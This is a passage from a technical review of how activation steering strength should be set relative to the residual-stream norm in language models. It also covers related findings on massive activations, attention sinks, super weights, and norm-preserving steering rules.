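The study's other masks are more informative about fragility. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 86.69% to 57.52% when Shi and colleagues masked random coordinates of the first token, and to 29.10% when they masked the coordinates with the largest activations. Random guessing would score about 25%.

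The effect of masking also depends on how many layers are masked. Masking the first token completely in all layers from the emergence layer on cut the five-benchmark average to 37.89%. For the maths tests, Shi and colleagues masked it in only one layer, and complete masking there lowered the Math500 score from 43.00% to 38.33% and left the GSM8K score about the same. The benchmarks differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but removing attention to the first token in one layer seems to do only moderate harm. Sun, Chen and colleagues also intervened at one layer, with far worse results. They changed the residual stream itself, so every later layer lost the massive activations too.

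### Models that work without massive activations

Although a pre-norm model depends on its massive activations, other language models may not need them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different forms of normalisation. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
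| Ordinary pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sublayer outputs normalised as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function applied to each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The models with much smaller activations predicted text at least as well and still had attention sinks. Larger activations didn't bring stronger sinks. Without weight decay, the largest activation in a pre-norm model rose to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell to 33.8% and perplexity got slightly worse.

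Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head. It developed no massive activations and performed as well as the ordinary version. Massive activations thus appear to be one way to supply a constant that attention can use. Removing them breaks a model that has learned to rely on them, even though a model with a different design might never have needed them.

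### Single weights that can ruin a model

Models are also fragile to changes in the weights that produce massive activations. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single parameter can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such parameters super weights and find them by looking for spikes in the input and output of the matrix that writes an MLP's output to the residual stream.

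A summary by Apple, whose researchers carried out the work, lists the positions of the super weights. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight is in the second layer and connects neuron 7890 of the MLP to coordinate 2533 of the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already found massive activations at that coordinate. Mao and colleagues later found that neuron 7890 was one of two neurons that dominate the MLP's output when their trigger coordinate is large. These three findings came from different methods and agree on the location. The super weights listed for Llama 2 13B and Mistral-7B also write to coordinates with massive activations.

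Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models by zeroing one to six published weights in each. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights made no difference, and they conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they chose these weights by size rather than by the activations the weights cause, and Apple reports that removing thousands of other outlier weights, some larger than the super weight, does little damage. The study may therefore have missed the critical weights in those five models.

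As with deleted layers, a single benchmark can understate the damage. In the same study, OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

Changing large weights can be harmful even when training chooses the changes. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 weights they ranked highest in OLMo-1B, and accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.65% to 26.30%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the MLPs' output matrices instead raised it to 64.18%, though they ran that comparison only once. In *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, Qin (2026) also reports damage from masking just 3 to 10 neurons. Almost all of them were in the output matrices of MLPs, mostly in outer layers.

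### Consequences for steering and measurement

There is good reason to leave the first token out when steering, since a vector sized for ordinary tokens would barely change its direction. In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, the first token's two largest coordinates alone give it a norm of about 2,970. An ordinary token, whose coordinates have a median magnitude of 0.2, has a norm of about 19 if those coordinates are roughly normally distributed. A perpendicular steering vector of norm 19 would turn the ordinary token by 45 degrees but the first token by only 0.4 degrees.

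Steering the first token could do harm if the software scales the steering vector to each token's own norm. The first token would then receive a vector of norm 2,970, which could change the keys and values that all later tokens read. Before the emergence layer, the first token's stream still has an ordinary norm, so even a modest vector might turn it enough to weaken or prevent the massive activation. The experiment on coordinate 894 shows that changing the first token can have this effect, although it took a large change. None of these studies compared steering with and without the first token, so the size of the risk in practice is unknown.

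Skipping position 0 isn't always enough. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or newline also needs to be skipped. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) shows massive activations at positions 0, 20 and 21 in one example from a speech system built on LLaMA3.2-3B. It is safer to run sample texts through the model and list every token that meets the criterion of Sun, Chen and colleagues.

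These tokens can also distort a steering vector built from a difference of means. Suppose each response has 20 tokens, and the responses in one set contain a token with a value of 2,557 at one coordinate, while those in the other set don't. The averages then differ by about 128 at that coordinate, nearly seven times the norm of an ordinary token. The resulting vector would mostly represent the presence of a period, for example, rather than the intended concept. Excluding these tokens from the averages avoids this. In experiments that remove coordinates from the stream, replacing massive activations with their mean is much safer than setting them to zero.

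Massive activations can also keep the mean norm nearly flat across layers while most tokens' norms grow. With the LLaMA2-7B figures, if the nine ordinary tokens of a ten-token prompt doubled in norm, from 19 to 38, the mean would rise by only 5%, from 314 to 331. Someone using the mean to find stable layers might therefore choose layers where the norms of nine tokens out of ten are growing quickly.

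## Steering strength relative to the residual stream

A steering coefficient has no fixed meaning, because the residual stream it acts on differs in length between layers, tokens and models. The relative dose corrects for this. If an intervention adds $\alpha v$ at layer $l$, where the stream has typical norm $n_l$, the dose is

$$\eta_l = \frac{\|\alpha v\|}{n_l}.$$

If the residual stream has norm 50 at one layer and 400 at a later layer, a steering vector of norm 20 has 40% of the stream's norm at the first and 5% at the second. The same vector is therefore one-eighth as strong relative to the stream at the later layer.

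*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) calls this quantity relative perturbation strength and reports it next to each coefficient. It rescales all the steering vectors at a layer to the same norm, so that a given coefficient adds a perturbation of the same size for every behaviour at that layer. Comparing layers or models also requires dividing the perturbation's norm by the norm of the unsteered stream.

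The same dose, meaning steering strength relative to the residual stream, can require very different raw coefficients in different models. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, coefficients of 40 to 60 in a Qwen model gave doses of 0.09 to 0.14. A Llama model needed a coefficient of only 2 for a matching dose, and the effects were similar. The paper takes this as evidence that the dose matters and the raw coefficient doesn't. This is plausible, but a stronger test would also give the two models unequal doses and check whether the effects differ.

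The 4-bit Qwen model's residual stream had a norm of about 430 at layer 10, compared with about 50 in 16-bit versions. The paper attributes the difference to the 4-bit weights. That would be surprising, since they approximate the original weights and should produce activations with similar norms. The gap could also arise if one average included the first token and the other didn't. Measuring the norm in the configuration that will be steered, with the same tokens each time, avoids the problem.

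Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how raw units can contribute to a false finding. They built difference-of-means vectors for concepts such as Paris in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The vectors' norms ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the stream's norm, with no clear relation to model size. With a raw coefficient and a fixed layer, steering seemed to get steadily stronger as models grew. The trend was no longer significant once Wu and colleagues scaled the vectors to the stream and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. Units weren't the only cause, since a better measure of the effect showed no significant trend even in raw units.

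### Rotation and the new norm

An added vector turns the stream in the same way as a layer's own update. If it is perpendicular to the stream, the formulas given earlier for the angle $\varphi$ and the change in norm from $n$ to $n'$ reduce to

$$\varphi = \arctan \eta, \qquad n' = n\sqrt{1+\eta^2}.$$

The next normalisation divides the sum of the residual stream and the steering vector by its RMS, so the original residual stream reaches the next sublayer at $1/\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ of its usual size.

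| Relative dose | Rotation | New norm (old norm = 1) | Size of earlier content after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9° | 1.001 | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 21.8° | 1.08 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 1.12 | 89% |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 71% |
| 2 | 63.4° | 2.24 | 45% |

A steering vector that is small relative to the residual stream hardly affects the content already there. When their norms are equal, the next sublayer receives the steering vector and the model's own content at equal strength, and when the steering vector's norm is twice as large, it dominates. Some methods rescale the sum to the residual stream's original norm, which preserves the change in direction while keeping later layers' outputs at their usual size relative to the stream.

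A steering vector may not be perpendicular to the residual stream, in which case the sign of its coefficient affects how far it turns the stream. For example, if the cosine between the two is 0.5 and the scaled vector has the same norm as the stream, adding it turns the stream by 30 degrees, but subtracting it turns the stream by 60 degrees. An experiment that steers towards and away from a concept with coefficients of equal size may therefore rotate the stream by quite different amounts.

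### Dilution by later layers

Growth of the norm dilutes an added vector just as it does the model's own earlier outputs. If the norm grows by a factor $g$ per layer and no layer responds to the vector, the dose after $k$ layers is

$$\eta_{l+k} = \eta_l\, g^{-k}.$$

In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream's norm grows by 4.5% a layer, so a steering vector added at 0.4 times that norm falls to about 0.17 times the norm after 20 layers, and the rotation it causes falls from 22 to 9 degrees. The growth rate differs between models. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) measured Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the opening lines of *Moby Dick* and found that the average norm grew about linearly and was roughly equal to the layer number. A vector added at layer 15 of that model would lose about half its relative size by layer 30.

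Dilution complicates the comparison between layers. Consider a stream whose norm grows from 50 at an early layer to 400 at the end:

| Norm where the vector is added | Norm of the vector | Dose there | Dose at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 160 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A vector of norm 20 makes the same direct contribution to the final residual stream at whichever layer it is added, but adding it early also changes the input to every layer in between. Suppose instead that the vector's norm is set to a fixed fraction of the stream's norm. If the stream's norm is eight times larger at the late layer, the late vector is eight times as long and contributes eight times as much directly to the prediction. Matching relative doses therefore equalises the disturbance to the next sublayer but not to the output.

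Wu and colleagues warn that scaling a steering vector to the stream's norm doesn't guarantee an equally strong effect across models, and the same is true across layers. They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of words such as "Eiffel" relative to words for a control concept. By this measure, steering worked best at about 80% of the model's depth in all five Qwen3 models. A vector added at a late layer can raise the scores of particular words directly, with little dilution, so this measure may favour late layers more than a test of reasoning or tone would.

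### When later layers amplify or correct a change

Dilution assumes that later layers ignore the added vector, but their outputs depend on their inputs. Let $a$ be the factor by which the difference between the steered and unsteered streams grows or shrinks at each layer. The dose after $k$ layers is then

$$\eta_{l+k} = \eta_l \left(\frac{a}{g}\right)^k .$$

If the residual stream's norm grows by a factor of $g = 1.045$ per layer, a steering vector added at 0.4 times that norm can either fade or grow in relative size. After 20 layers, the difference between the steered and unsteered activations is 0.06 times the norm if each layer shrinks it by 5%, and 1.1 times the norm if each layer enlarges it by 10%. Even modest amplification by each layer can therefore more than offset the growth in the norm. The difference can also change direction, so it may no longer resemble the original vector.

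GPT-2 Large appears to correct some changes to its early activations and amplify others, depending on the input. "The house was big" and "The house was in" differ only in their last token. An experimenter can record that token's early activations for both sentences, replace them with points on a path between the two, and watch how the output changes. For some pairs of sentences, the output hardly changes along most of the path, then switches abruptly from one result to the other. On the flat stretches, called activation plateaus, later layers largely correct the change, but near the edge of a plateau they amplify it.

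Plateaus become flatter and their edges sharper when there are more layers between the change and the point of measurement. The plateaus come mainly from the MLPs. Holding the MLPs' outputs constant along the path removes the plateaus, whereas holding the attention outputs constant makes little difference. The MLPs are most sensitive to their input near the edge, and these sensitivities roughly multiply from layer to layer. A version of the model without LayerNorm has nearly the same plateaus, so normalisation isn't necessary for them.

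If steering works similarly, a small steering vector might have no visible effect while a slightly larger one changes the output completely, and the model would have more room to correct an intervention at an early layer than at a late one. But this is an extrapolation. Some pairs of sentences produce no plateau, and the path connects two activations that real text produces, whereas a steering vector can push the residual stream to activations that no text would produce.

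### The dose that steering needs

Louapre found such a threshold when he tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made its model constantly mention the Golden Gate Bridge. He used a sparse autoencoder feature for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tried coefficients up to about 14 on 50 prompts. Below 5, the answers looked normal. Between 5 and 10, the model began to mention the tower, and its fluency and instruction-following dropped quickly, while at higher values it repeated the letter E.

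The best coefficient was 8.5, a relative dose of about 0.57. Fluency at this setting averaged 0.78 out of 2 on 400 prompts, compared with 1.55 for the unsteered model when it was simply told to mention the Eiffel Tower, so even the best dose was quite damaging. No single coefficient suited every prompt. "Who are you?" gave a good result at 8 and gibberish at 11, but a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect at 8 and a clear mention of the tower at 11. An experimenter can use the stream's norm to decide roughly where to search, but the usable range is narrow and depends on the prompt.

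Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this. In a simplified model, they prove that most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as the steering coefficient increases. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a range of coefficients where the concept stands out before a few tokens dominate. They suggest adapting the coefficient to the prompt because the peaks shift with it. The model treats each concept as a separate set of words and maps the steered vector directly to word scores, without normalisation. A narrow optimum can therefore arise without any growth in the residual stream.

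Wu and colleagues also found that steering's effect rose and then fell as strength increased. They set the vector's norm to between 0.25 and 8 times the residual stream's, and the effect peaked at low to intermediate strengths. The best strength varied between models, so even a strength set relative to the stream's norm doesn't carry over exactly from one model to another.

Steering vectors can also be scaled relative to differences that occur naturally between inputs. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with emotion vectors, sets a coefficient of 1 equal to the average difference between emotional and neutral inputs. At layers 22 to 24, the norms of these differences were 33 to 59, while those of the residual stream were about 244 to 391. The paper rejects scaling by the stream's norm because a coefficient of 1 would then be about seven times the natural difference.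 However, a smaller coefficient would avoid this problem, since about 0.14 on that scale would add the same vector as 1 on the paper's scale. Reporting both scales is more informative than reporting only one.

| Source | Layer | Norm of stream | Norm of added vector | Relative dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louapre | 15 | about 15 | 8.5 | 0.57 |
| *Rule vs. Consequence* | 10 | about 430 | 40–60 | 0.09–0.14 |
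| *FearCaut-Qwen*, coefficient of 1 | 22–24 | 244–391 | 33–59 | about 0.14 |

The rows come from different models, tasks and kinds of vector, so the fourfold difference in steering strength doesn't show that the Llama model can be steered more strongly without harm. A sparse autoencoder feature may be a less efficient steering direction than a difference of means computed for the task.

Steering at low strength doesn't guarantee that activations remain typical of the model either. *Rule vs. Consequence* reported that 94.2% of coordinates stayed within three standard deviations of their usual mean at its strongest setting, and took this as evidence that the activations remained in their normal range. If the values were normally distributed, 99.7% would fall within three standard deviations without steering. The check also treats each coordinate separately, so it would not detect unusual combinations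 of individually ordinary values.

### Scaling by the layer's norm or by each token's norm

The relative dose uses one typical norm for each layer, but norms vary between tokens. Suppose three tokens have norms of 40, 50 and 60. A vector scaled to 40% of the average norm has norm 20, so the tokens get doses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.33. Scaling by each token's own norm adds vectors of norm 16, 20 and 24, so every token gets a dose of 0.4 and turns by the same angle.

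Wu and colleagues scale by the norm of the layer. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale by the token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering vector rescaled to norm 1. They point out that a fixed coefficient could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, and they test values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on three models.

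The choice of scaling makes little difference at the last token of a prompt, where the norms that Dalili and colleagues measured usually varied by less than 10% within a layer. With a spread of 8%, the actual dose for a nominal 0.4 would mostly fall between 0.37 and 0.43. At tokens with massive activations, however, per-token scaling adds the very long vectors described earlier, so it should skip those tokens or begin with the first token the model generates.

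When steering at several layers, the total added also depends on which norm sets the scale. Suppose we add the same vector, perpendicular to the original stream, at five successive layers with a dose of 0.5, and the layers themselves add nothing. Scaling each addition to the unsteered stream's norm makes the additions total 2.5 times that norm. If we scale to each token's current norm instead, each addition enlarges the next, and the total reaches 4.3 times the original norm.

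Steering with equal strength at every token also differs from how a prompt changes a model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how far an instruction to show a particular trait moves the activations. The shift was larger in later layers, as expected given the residual stream's growing norm, but it varied widely between tokens. At some layers, the instruction added almost nothing new except at the first few tokens of the question. Per-token scaling corrects for differences in norm, but it doesn't identify the tokens where the change should be large.

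The same measurements gave a clue to where steering works, based on the size of a relevant change rather than the norm of the stream. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, earlier researchers had chosen to steer at the last layer where the instruction still added a lot, or at the layer right after it.

Xenos and colleagues also show how much steering depends on the vector's direction. They remove the parts of a steering vector along which other concepts vary more than the target concept does. They tested this on AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether steered text shows the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Scores rose by 75% to 151% over the ordinary difference-of-means vector. Both kinds of vector could use the same range of strengths relative to the residual stream, so the gain came from the direction.

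In one test, about 90% of the examples used to build the vectors came from a single group of topics. Without the correction, the vectors had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for that topic group, which leaves only about 53% of each vector's length outside that direction. The relative dose measures everything added, whether or not it is useful, so a nominal dose of 0.4 delivers at most 0.21 of anything other than the topic direction.

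### Vectors far larger than natural changes

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, asked whether successful steering recreates the activations a model has when it does a task naturally. They used function vectors, which come from the outputs of selected attention heads. For English-to-Spanish translation, for example, they wrote prompts with ten correct word pairs and a new word to translate, along with shuffled versions that paired the words with the wrong translations. They averaged the outputs of the heads that did most to restore correct answers and added the result at the last token of shuffled prompts.

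The reference intervention replaced the last token's stream at the chosen layer and all later ones with the stream from the correct prompt. This raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, and that gain was set to 1. The Qwen model had to put verbs in the past tense, with the vector added at layer 7, and the Llama model had to translate, with the vector added at layer 8.

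| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Stream copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its tuned size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The natural change was the difference in activations between the shuffled and correct prompts at that token and layer. Its median norm was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors that worked were much larger, with a norm of 210.80 in Qwen (77 times the natural change) and 20.22 in Llama (26 times).

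Shih and colleagues' ratios compare the steering vector with a change in the stream, not with the stream itself, so they aren't relative doses. If the stream's norm at layer 8 of a Llama model were about 8, as Louapre measured, a vector of norm 20 would be a relative dose of about 2.5. It would turn the stream by 68 degrees if it were perpendicular to it. Shih and colleagues also used only one setting for each model, chosen because steering worked well there. They acknowledge that the natural change may be small because the information about the task sits at other tokens or builds up over several layers. The ratios therefore show that effective steering can be very unnatural, but they aren't typical values for steering in general.

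Size alone didn't explain the function vector's success either. In Llama, four other directions at the same norm scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, three related directions matched or beat the function vector, scoring 0.612 to 0.665, while a random direction scored 0.175. A large vector can therefore produce the desired answer without being specific to the task, and the only way to detect this is to compare directions at equal norm.

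Shih and colleagues also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Early subtraction removed the task-specific effect. The later layers evidently hadn't turned the vector into a lasting state of their own and still depended on its presence in the stream, so dilution is a real problem for such a vector.

Edits with much smaller norms than the function vectors can also change what a model does if they alter something the model uses. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a model to write down the state of a puzzle after every move. They then edited the residual stream at one of these state tokens, using the average difference between two states. The next state followed the edit in 80% of cases for one version of the puzzle and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank.

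### Comparing layers with a fixed coefficient

An older layer-by-layer test shows that a fixed coefficient is hard to interpret. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered GPT-2 small towards beauty, coffee and dogs at every layer. The success rate rose modestly with depth for ordinary steering vectors. It rose sharply at late layers for the logit lens and the tuned lens, two methods that edit the stream through its predicted word scores. With much larger coefficients, all three methods succeeded almost every time at every layer.

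The residual stream in GPT-2 small grows roughly eightfold in magnitude with depth, so a steering vector of constant length would have changed it proportionally less at later layers. Bhalla and colleagues stress that a fixed coefficient didn't change the stream by a fixed proportion. For example, steering vectors computed separately at each layer can differ in length. The test therefore can't show whether some layers respond better to steering or were steered more strongly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the strength needs tuning for each method, model and layer.

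They also found that changes of the same relative size did different amounts of damage depending on the method. Even the smallest edits through word scores made the text clearly less coherent, while other methods degraded it more gradually. Perplexity didn't measure this damage reliably, because endless repetition is easy for a model to predict. Someone testing whether steering stays within a capability budget could miss a complete collapse if they checked only the perplexity of the generated text.

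Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, report a collapse that they attribute to the norm of the residual stream. They steered Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoder features related to refusal, using coefficients from 0.25 to 20. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that never reached the target |
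|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 77% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 85% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 92% | No usable result |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 48% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 86% | 46% |

At layer 24 of the smaller model, the output became incoherent across much of the range of coefficients. Khan and colleagues give norms of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. They argue that the same coefficients therefore steered the model about 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24, which made the output incoherent.

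This explanation conflicts with their own formula, $h' = h + \alpha v$, which doesn't include the norm of the stream. If the feature vectors have norm 1, the largest coefficient gives a dose of 0.27 at layer 22 and only 0.11 at layer 24. Steering should then have been weaker at layer 24, not destructive.

The software may instead have multiplied each coefficient by the norm, as the explanation implies. The added vector and the stream would then both be 2.5 times as long at layer 24, so the relative dose would be the same and the larger norm still couldn't explain the collapse by itself. A better explanation might be that the model has only 26 layers, so almost none remain after layer 24 to dilute or correct the change. But the median coefficient that worked at layer 22 was 3. If it was multiplied by the norm, the added vector would be three times as long as the stream and would turn it by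 72 degrees, which is hard to reconcile with fluent refusals. The coefficients may have involved some other scaling that the formula leaves out.

By contrast, Khan and colleagues say that many features at layer 36 of the larger model needed coefficients beyond their range, so the steering there was too weak. This is consistent with a vector of fixed size having less effect where the residual stream's norm is larger. They describe both results as signs that steering is harder in deeper layers, but too much force at one layer and too little at another are opposite problems. Their refusal test also makes the layer 36 result less certain, because it searches for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts gibberish as a failure to refuse. They filtered out the worst outputs, but any remaining gibberish could make excessive steering look like weak steering.

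Their results for Llama-3.1-8B are easier to interpret. All 300 features reached the target at both layers tested, with an average coefficient of 6.11 at layer 15 and 6.71 at layer 23. If the vectors had norm 1 and the stream's norm was close to the layer number, as Louapre found, these coefficients were about 0.41 and 0.29 of the stream's norm. On those assumptions, the norm rose by about half between the two layers, while the required coefficient rose by only 10%. This fits dilution, in which a vector of a given length contributes equally to the final stream whichever layer it is added at. The comparison is rough because the features differed between the layers and the experiment tried few coefficients between 3 and 20.

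To find out why steering collapsed at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, one could record the norm of the added vector and repeat the test at layers 22 and 24, keeping that norm at the same fraction of the residual stream norm in both. If layer 24 still collapsed first, something other than relative steering strength would have to be the cause, such as the small number of layers left. If the difference disappeared, it would have come only from how strongly the experiment steered each layer relative to its residual stream.

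## Direction and norm in probing and steering

Adding a steering vector usually changes both the direction and the length of the residual stream. Matching the relative dose across layers matches both changes at once, so it can't show which of them changes the model's behaviour and which damages its output. Separating them means splitting the activation into a norm and a direction,

$$h = r\,u, \qquad r = \|h\|, \quad \|u\| = 1,$$

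and changing $r$ and $u$ independently. In a pre-norm model every sublayer receives only the direction, so a concept that the model uses should be readable from $u$. The norm could still matter for steering, because it determines how much the outputs of later layers count.

### Which part carries the concept

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. For each model and dataset they trained one linear probe on the raw activation $h$, one on the direction $u$ and one on the norm $r$ alone. Four of the 28 combinations show the pattern:

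| Model | Dataset | Raw | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SST-2 | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CivilComments | 80.6% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | IMDB | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% |

Removing the norm never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. The norm alone gave 45% to 58%, which is close to guessing.

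For most of these models, the raw and direction-only probes were almost certain to agree. At the layer the researchers later steered, the norms of last prompt tokens varied by only 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models, so dividing by the norm was almost the same as dividing by a constant. Gemma-2-9B-it is a harder test because its norms varied by 53%, but its direction-only probes still did almost as well as the raw ones. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's wide spread comes from normalising sublayer outputs. But Dalili and colleagues found a spread of at most 13% beyond the first layers of Gemma-2-2B, which has the same design, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

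The norm-only probe is also limited, because a linear probe on a single number can only set a threshold. It would miss a concept that made the norm unusually large in some cases and unusually small in others. Still, the result fits what normalisation implies, and makes it unlikely that a layer's norm carries any information about which of these concepts are present there.

### Six steering rules at equal angles

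The same study then asked what the norm does during steering. It defines an activation's concept score as $c = u \cdot s$, the cosine between the activation and a steering direction $s$ of norm 1. The direction came from the difference of means over 256 pairs of contrasting completions. If $v$ is the unit vector along the part of $u$ perpendicular to $s$, the six rules are:

| Rule | Steered activation | Keeps each token's norm | Same score at every token |
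|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | $h + \alpha s$ | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | $h + \alpha s$, returned to norm $r$ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | $h + \alpha s$, with $\alpha$ set for each token | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | $r(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v)$ | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rotation | $h$ turned towards $s$ by a set angle | Yes | No |
| Spherical steering with norm scaling | $\beta r(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v)$ | Only if $\beta = 1$ | Yes |

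Here $\gamma$ is the target concept score. To reach it by matched addition, each token needs

$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right).$$

For a token that starts perpendicular to $s$, this is a relative dose of $\gamma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, and the norm rises by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. A target of 0.3 takes a dose of 0.31 and raises the norm by 5%, while a target of 0.7 takes 0.98 and raises it by 40%.

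Aparin and Gaintseva steered each model at one layer, at a relative depth of 75%, and changed the activations at every token position. They tried target concept scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For the rules that use one strength for all tokens, they searched for the strength that brought the average concept score to the target. They measured damage by perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

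Matched addition and spherical steering give each token's activation the same direction and differ only in its norm. They performed about equally well at low targets. At high targets, spherical steering raised perplexity and lowered MMLU accuracy much more than matched addition did, even though it left the norm unchanged.

The rule with norm scaling isolates the effect of the norm, because $\beta$ changes only the length of the steered activation. The table compares an unchanged norm ($\beta = 1$) with one raised by 20% ($\beta = 1.2$, the largest value tested). Perplexity is given as a multiple of the unsteered model's, task gains are in percentage points, and the angle again assumes that a token's activation starts perpendicular to $s$.

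| Target score | Turn | Perplexity, norm kept | Perplexity, norm +20% | Task gain, norm kept | Task gain, norm +20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At the highest target, the longer vector cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and gave the best result in all 70 folds. The 70-billion-parameter model strongly affects the averages. Its perplexity rose 453-fold with the norm kept and 282-fold with it raised, but the ordering was the same for that model.

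Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the norm controls stability, but the table supports a narrower claim. The norm makes a large difference only where the model is already unusable, whether perplexity has risen 84-fold or 152-fold. At a target of 0.3, which gives most of the attainable task gain, changing the norm by 20% changes perplexity by about 1%. Even that target raises perplexity by 70%, and only the weakest setting would fit a capability budget that allowed a 10% rise. Overall, perplexity depended much more on the angle through which steering turned the activation than on the activation's norm afterward.

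Their explanation for the norm's effect is also doubtful. They suggest that the norm limits how much information a token can hold, so a strongly steered token needs a longer vector to keep its other content. But the next sublayer receives the same normalised input whether $\beta$ is 0.9 or 1.2. The extra length matters only when that sublayer adds its output, which counts for 17% less in a stream that is 20% longer. Perplexity may therefore fall because the last quarter of the model, which receives unfamiliar input, has less influence on the prediction. One could test this by fixing the later layers' outputs at their unsteered values and changing $\beta$ again.

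### The case for keeping the norm fixed

The norm-preserving rules come from two earlier methods that Aparin and Gaintseva build on, Angular Steering (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) and Spherical Steering (You and colleagues, 2026). The argument for these rules is that addition makes activations longer than those the later layers normally receive, and that preventing this loses nothing if the norm carries no information about the concept. The probe results support the second half of the argument. Spherical steering also reached the highest task score of the five main rules, at a target of 0.5.

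A norm-preserving rule returns each token to its own norm, so the fact that norms differ across tokens is not a good objection to it. A better objection is that, with the norm fixed, strengthening the concept shrinks the rest of the activation. At a target of 0.7, the part perpendicular to the concept drops to 71% of its length if the activation started entirely perpendicular, while addition leaves that part unchanged. Later layers then add outputs of ordinary size to a stream that contains less of the original content.

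The evidence that fixing the norm does harm isn't consistent, though. Plain and rescaled addition also differ only in norm, and their perplexities stayed close at every strength. If a fixed norm were harmful in general, rescaling should have hurt here as well. Fixed rotation did much worse than rescaled addition at high targets, although both preserve the norm. Adding one vector barely turns a token whose activation has a very large norm, whereas a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token has such an activation, and its keys are important for many attention heads. Turning it may therefore account for part of the damage, but the comparison doesn't isolate that token's effect.

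For weak steering, the choice of whether to let the norm grow hardly matters, because adding the steering vector barely increases it. For strong steering, the test with norm scaling supports letting the norm grow, but it used only one layer in each model, with about a quarter of the network remaining. If the norm acts by changing how much the later layers contribute, its effect should depend on how many layers remain, which an experiment at one relative depth can't measure.

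### Equal norm ratio and cosine, different failures

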